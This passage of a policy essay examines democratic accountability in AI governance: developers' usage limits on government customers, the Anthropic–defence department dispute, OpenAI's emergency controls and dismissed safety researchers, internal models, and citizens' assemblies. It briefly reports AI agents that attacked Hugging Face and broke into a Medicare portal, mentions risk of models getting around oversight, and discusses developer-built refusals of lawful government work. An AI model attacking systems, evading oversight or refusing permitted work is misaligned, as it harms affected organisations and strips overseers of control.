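A government that buys a frontier model also gets the limits its developer has placed on it. Guzman Piedrahita's group argues that this moves authority over values from elected officials to a company. The benefits agency's model, for instance, might not draft an accusation of fraud without stronger evidence than the law requires. Many claimants would be grateful for that stricter standard, but unelected people at the company would have set it.

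Anthropic's dispute with the US defence department early in 2026 is the best-known conflict of this kind. Anthropic supplied its Claude models to the department but barred it from using them for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The department wanted to use them for any lawful purpose, and Anthropic refused. In late February, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's products, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, declared the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic sued. In March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation while it considered the case.

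The dispute was mostly about the terms on which Anthropic sold access, though people sometimes describe it as a fight over rules built into a model. The difference matters for accountability because a department can read a contract, object to a clause and look for another supplier. It might not discover a rule the developer trained into a model until the model refused to do something, and even then it might not be sure why.

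The department had a serious democratic argument. Voters choose a president, Congress writes the laws, and courts interpret them, while a private company answers mainly to its owners. If a supplier can forbid a lawful military operation, it has a veto that voters did not give it. The department also said it had no plans to use Claude for the two purposes Anthropic named.

Anthropic argued that AI wasn't yet reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, and that the law hadn't caught up with what AI makes possible in surveillance. A supplier in a free country can usually decline to sell a product for a use it considers wrong. A clerk can also refuse an unlawful order, and if AI replaces that clerk, a limit set by the developer may be one of the few remaining checks on the official who gives the order. But a developer, like a clerk, can be wrong, and its limits apply everywhere its model is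 used.

Guzman Piedrahita's group recommends that governments buy from several developers, so that no single company's values shape the whole state. When the department broke with Anthropic, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department within about a day. Having another supplier available kept one company from dictating terms to the government, but it also meant that one company's refusal couldn't restrain the government for long.

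Such limits are best set by legislation. If Congress banned a use of AI, the department would have to obey the ban no matter which model it bought, and voters would know whom to blame for the rule. Until then, developers could at least publish the rules they build into models for government use, so that agencies would know what they were buying and legislators could object to the rules.

### Who oversees the people with the switch?

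Control Room gives OpenAI more control over its models, and everyone benefits if that prevents another attack like the one on Hugging Face. But OpenAI decides what counts as an emergency, who may stop the models and when they start again. In Bovens's terms, the company has gained a powerful form of control without having to answer to any new forum.

Outsiders depend largely on OpenAI's staff for information about what happens inside the company. In the autumn of 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company said an investigation found they had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It said the dismissals had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out, and gave no further details.

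The researchers, however, say OpenAI punished them for being outspoken, according to *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (Huo, 2026). Korbak says the company told him the problem was how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the attack on Hugging Face. He says talking to METR was his job. Balesni was working with other companies on keeping AI models open to monitoring, and the three say he took care to remove sensitive details from anything he shared. In a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, they wrote that the way the company talked about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement, and they urged the company to keep its promise to let outside monitors in.

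An outsider can't tell which account is right. A company that handles dangerous technology needs rules about confidential information and the power to enforce them, but it could also use those rules to get rid of critics. Both accounts could be partly right, since the researchers may have broken a rule while serving the public. An independent body with access to the investigation could decide, but the three researchers had to take their complaint to groups that belong to the company.

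The case also exposes a weakness in independent audits. METR could investigate the attack properly only if OpenAI's employees spoke to it freely. An employee who thinks she could be fired for a badly judged message to an auditor will probably say less. Whistleblower laws should therefore protect people who talk to an appointed auditor, as well as people who go to a regulator or the press.

*OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) concludes that AI companies alone decide, for now, what the public learns about their safety incidents. That is slightly too strong, because California and the EU already require companies to report some serious incidents to officials. But it is close to the truth for voters, who may never see those reports. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in October, twenty House Democrats asked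 Altman to protect whistleblowers and to keep a pause on the company's models in place until independent oversight existed. They couldn't require this without a new law.

The question becomes more urgent if companies stop releasing their strongest models. Keeping a model internal prevents criminals from using it through an ordinary account, but it doesn't prevent the kind of incident that worried people most in 2026, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face and broke into the Medicare portal were also internal. It is also bad for accountability, because the company would have a far better tool than its rivals, its regulators or the public could use, and independent researchers could not examine it.

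Rules that apply only when a company releases a model would miss models that it only uses internally. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a governance framework to show how its practices fit new laws in California and Europe. The framework's risk assessments cover released models, but they cover internal models only in some cases, and only for the risk that the models get around oversight. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, goes further and describes alignment tests and close monitoring for models in internal use. Legislators who want to protect either human control or democratic accountability should require companies to report and admit inspectors from the time they train a model of a certain capability, whether or not they plan to sell it.

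### Giving the public a real decision

Regulators and auditors are specialists, so Danaher's worry about replacing rule by algorithm with rule by experts applies to them too. Bogiatzis-Gibbons similarly argues that in AI governance, standards bodies, data scientists and professional campaigners settle questions of values among themselves, using methods that shut most people out. For example, they may debate how to make a child protection tool fairer when the public might not want such a tool at all.

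He proposes two levels of democratic control. The weaker one covers only the state's own use of AI. Governments would have to disclose their systems, use them under laws that voters can influence, and accept supervision by an authority independent of the executive. His idea for that authority draws on Sun Yat-sen, the first president of the Republic of China, who wanted a separate "control" branch to watch over officials, which Taiwan still has. Public registers of AI systems, which Chile, Connecticut, Helsinki and Amsterdam have required, would be a starting point.

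A register would have helped the claimant at the benefits agency learn that software had scored her, but most people will never read one. Bogiatzis-Gibbons accepts that disclosure works only if enough journalists, charities and other groups have the time to study the disclosed information and explain it.

The stronger level of control extends to private AI, including whether anyone should use it in a given part of life. For this he suggests citizens' assemblies, in which ordinary people, usually chosen by lot, hear evidence and make recommendations. He doesn't want the public to guide every technical decision. His example from Kentucky suggests timing matters, though. The state withdrew an automated fraud detection system that made many errors, but social workers didn't get back the skills and tasks they had lost. An assembly that meets after an agency has reorganised around a system may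 have little left to decide.

Guzman Piedrahita's group gives another reason to consider assemblies. When a government asks for written comments on a plan, officials often treat a well-argued letter as a sign that the writer cares and knows the subject. AI can now write such a letter for anyone in seconds, and identity checks won't solve the problem, because real people submit the letters. An assembly of 100 people chosen by lot is much harder to overwhelm in this way.

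Critics object that ordinary people don't know enough about AI, and that assemblies take power from elected parliaments. Bogiatzis-Gibbons answers that parliament can create an assembly by law, limit its task and call expert witnesses. He adds that the witnesses must include experts who disagree, or whoever picks them can steer the result. He concedes that assemblies are expensive and that there are thousands of algorithms, so a country could hold only a few.

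The influence of a citizens' assembly depends heavily on what the government does with its recommendations. In 2017 an Irish assembly of 99 citizens and a chair recommended changing the constitution's near-total ban on abortion. The government held a referendum the next year, and voters repealed the ban. In France, 150 citizens proposed measures on climate change in 2020. President Emmanuel Macron had promised to pass them on "without filter", but his government weakened or dropped many of them. An assembly on AI would need a guarantee that its recommendations will be put to a vote, as in Ireland, perhaps a binding one in parliament within six months.

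Assemblies are much better suited to political choices, such as the cut-off score for refusing benefit claims, where no expert knows the right answer. An assembly could hear from claimants, caseworkers and taxpayers, and recommend a limit on wrongful refusals for parliament to put into law. Assemblies are too slow to halt an agent, however, and poorly placed to judge whether a training run is safe.

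A national assembly also has no authority over a company abroad. Australians can't vote on how OpenAI trains its models in San Francisco, but they can decide what their government buys and what a foreign company must do to operate in Australia. Their government has promised legislation on AI incidents for 2027, so there is time to ask an assembly what the new regulator should be able to demand of companies.
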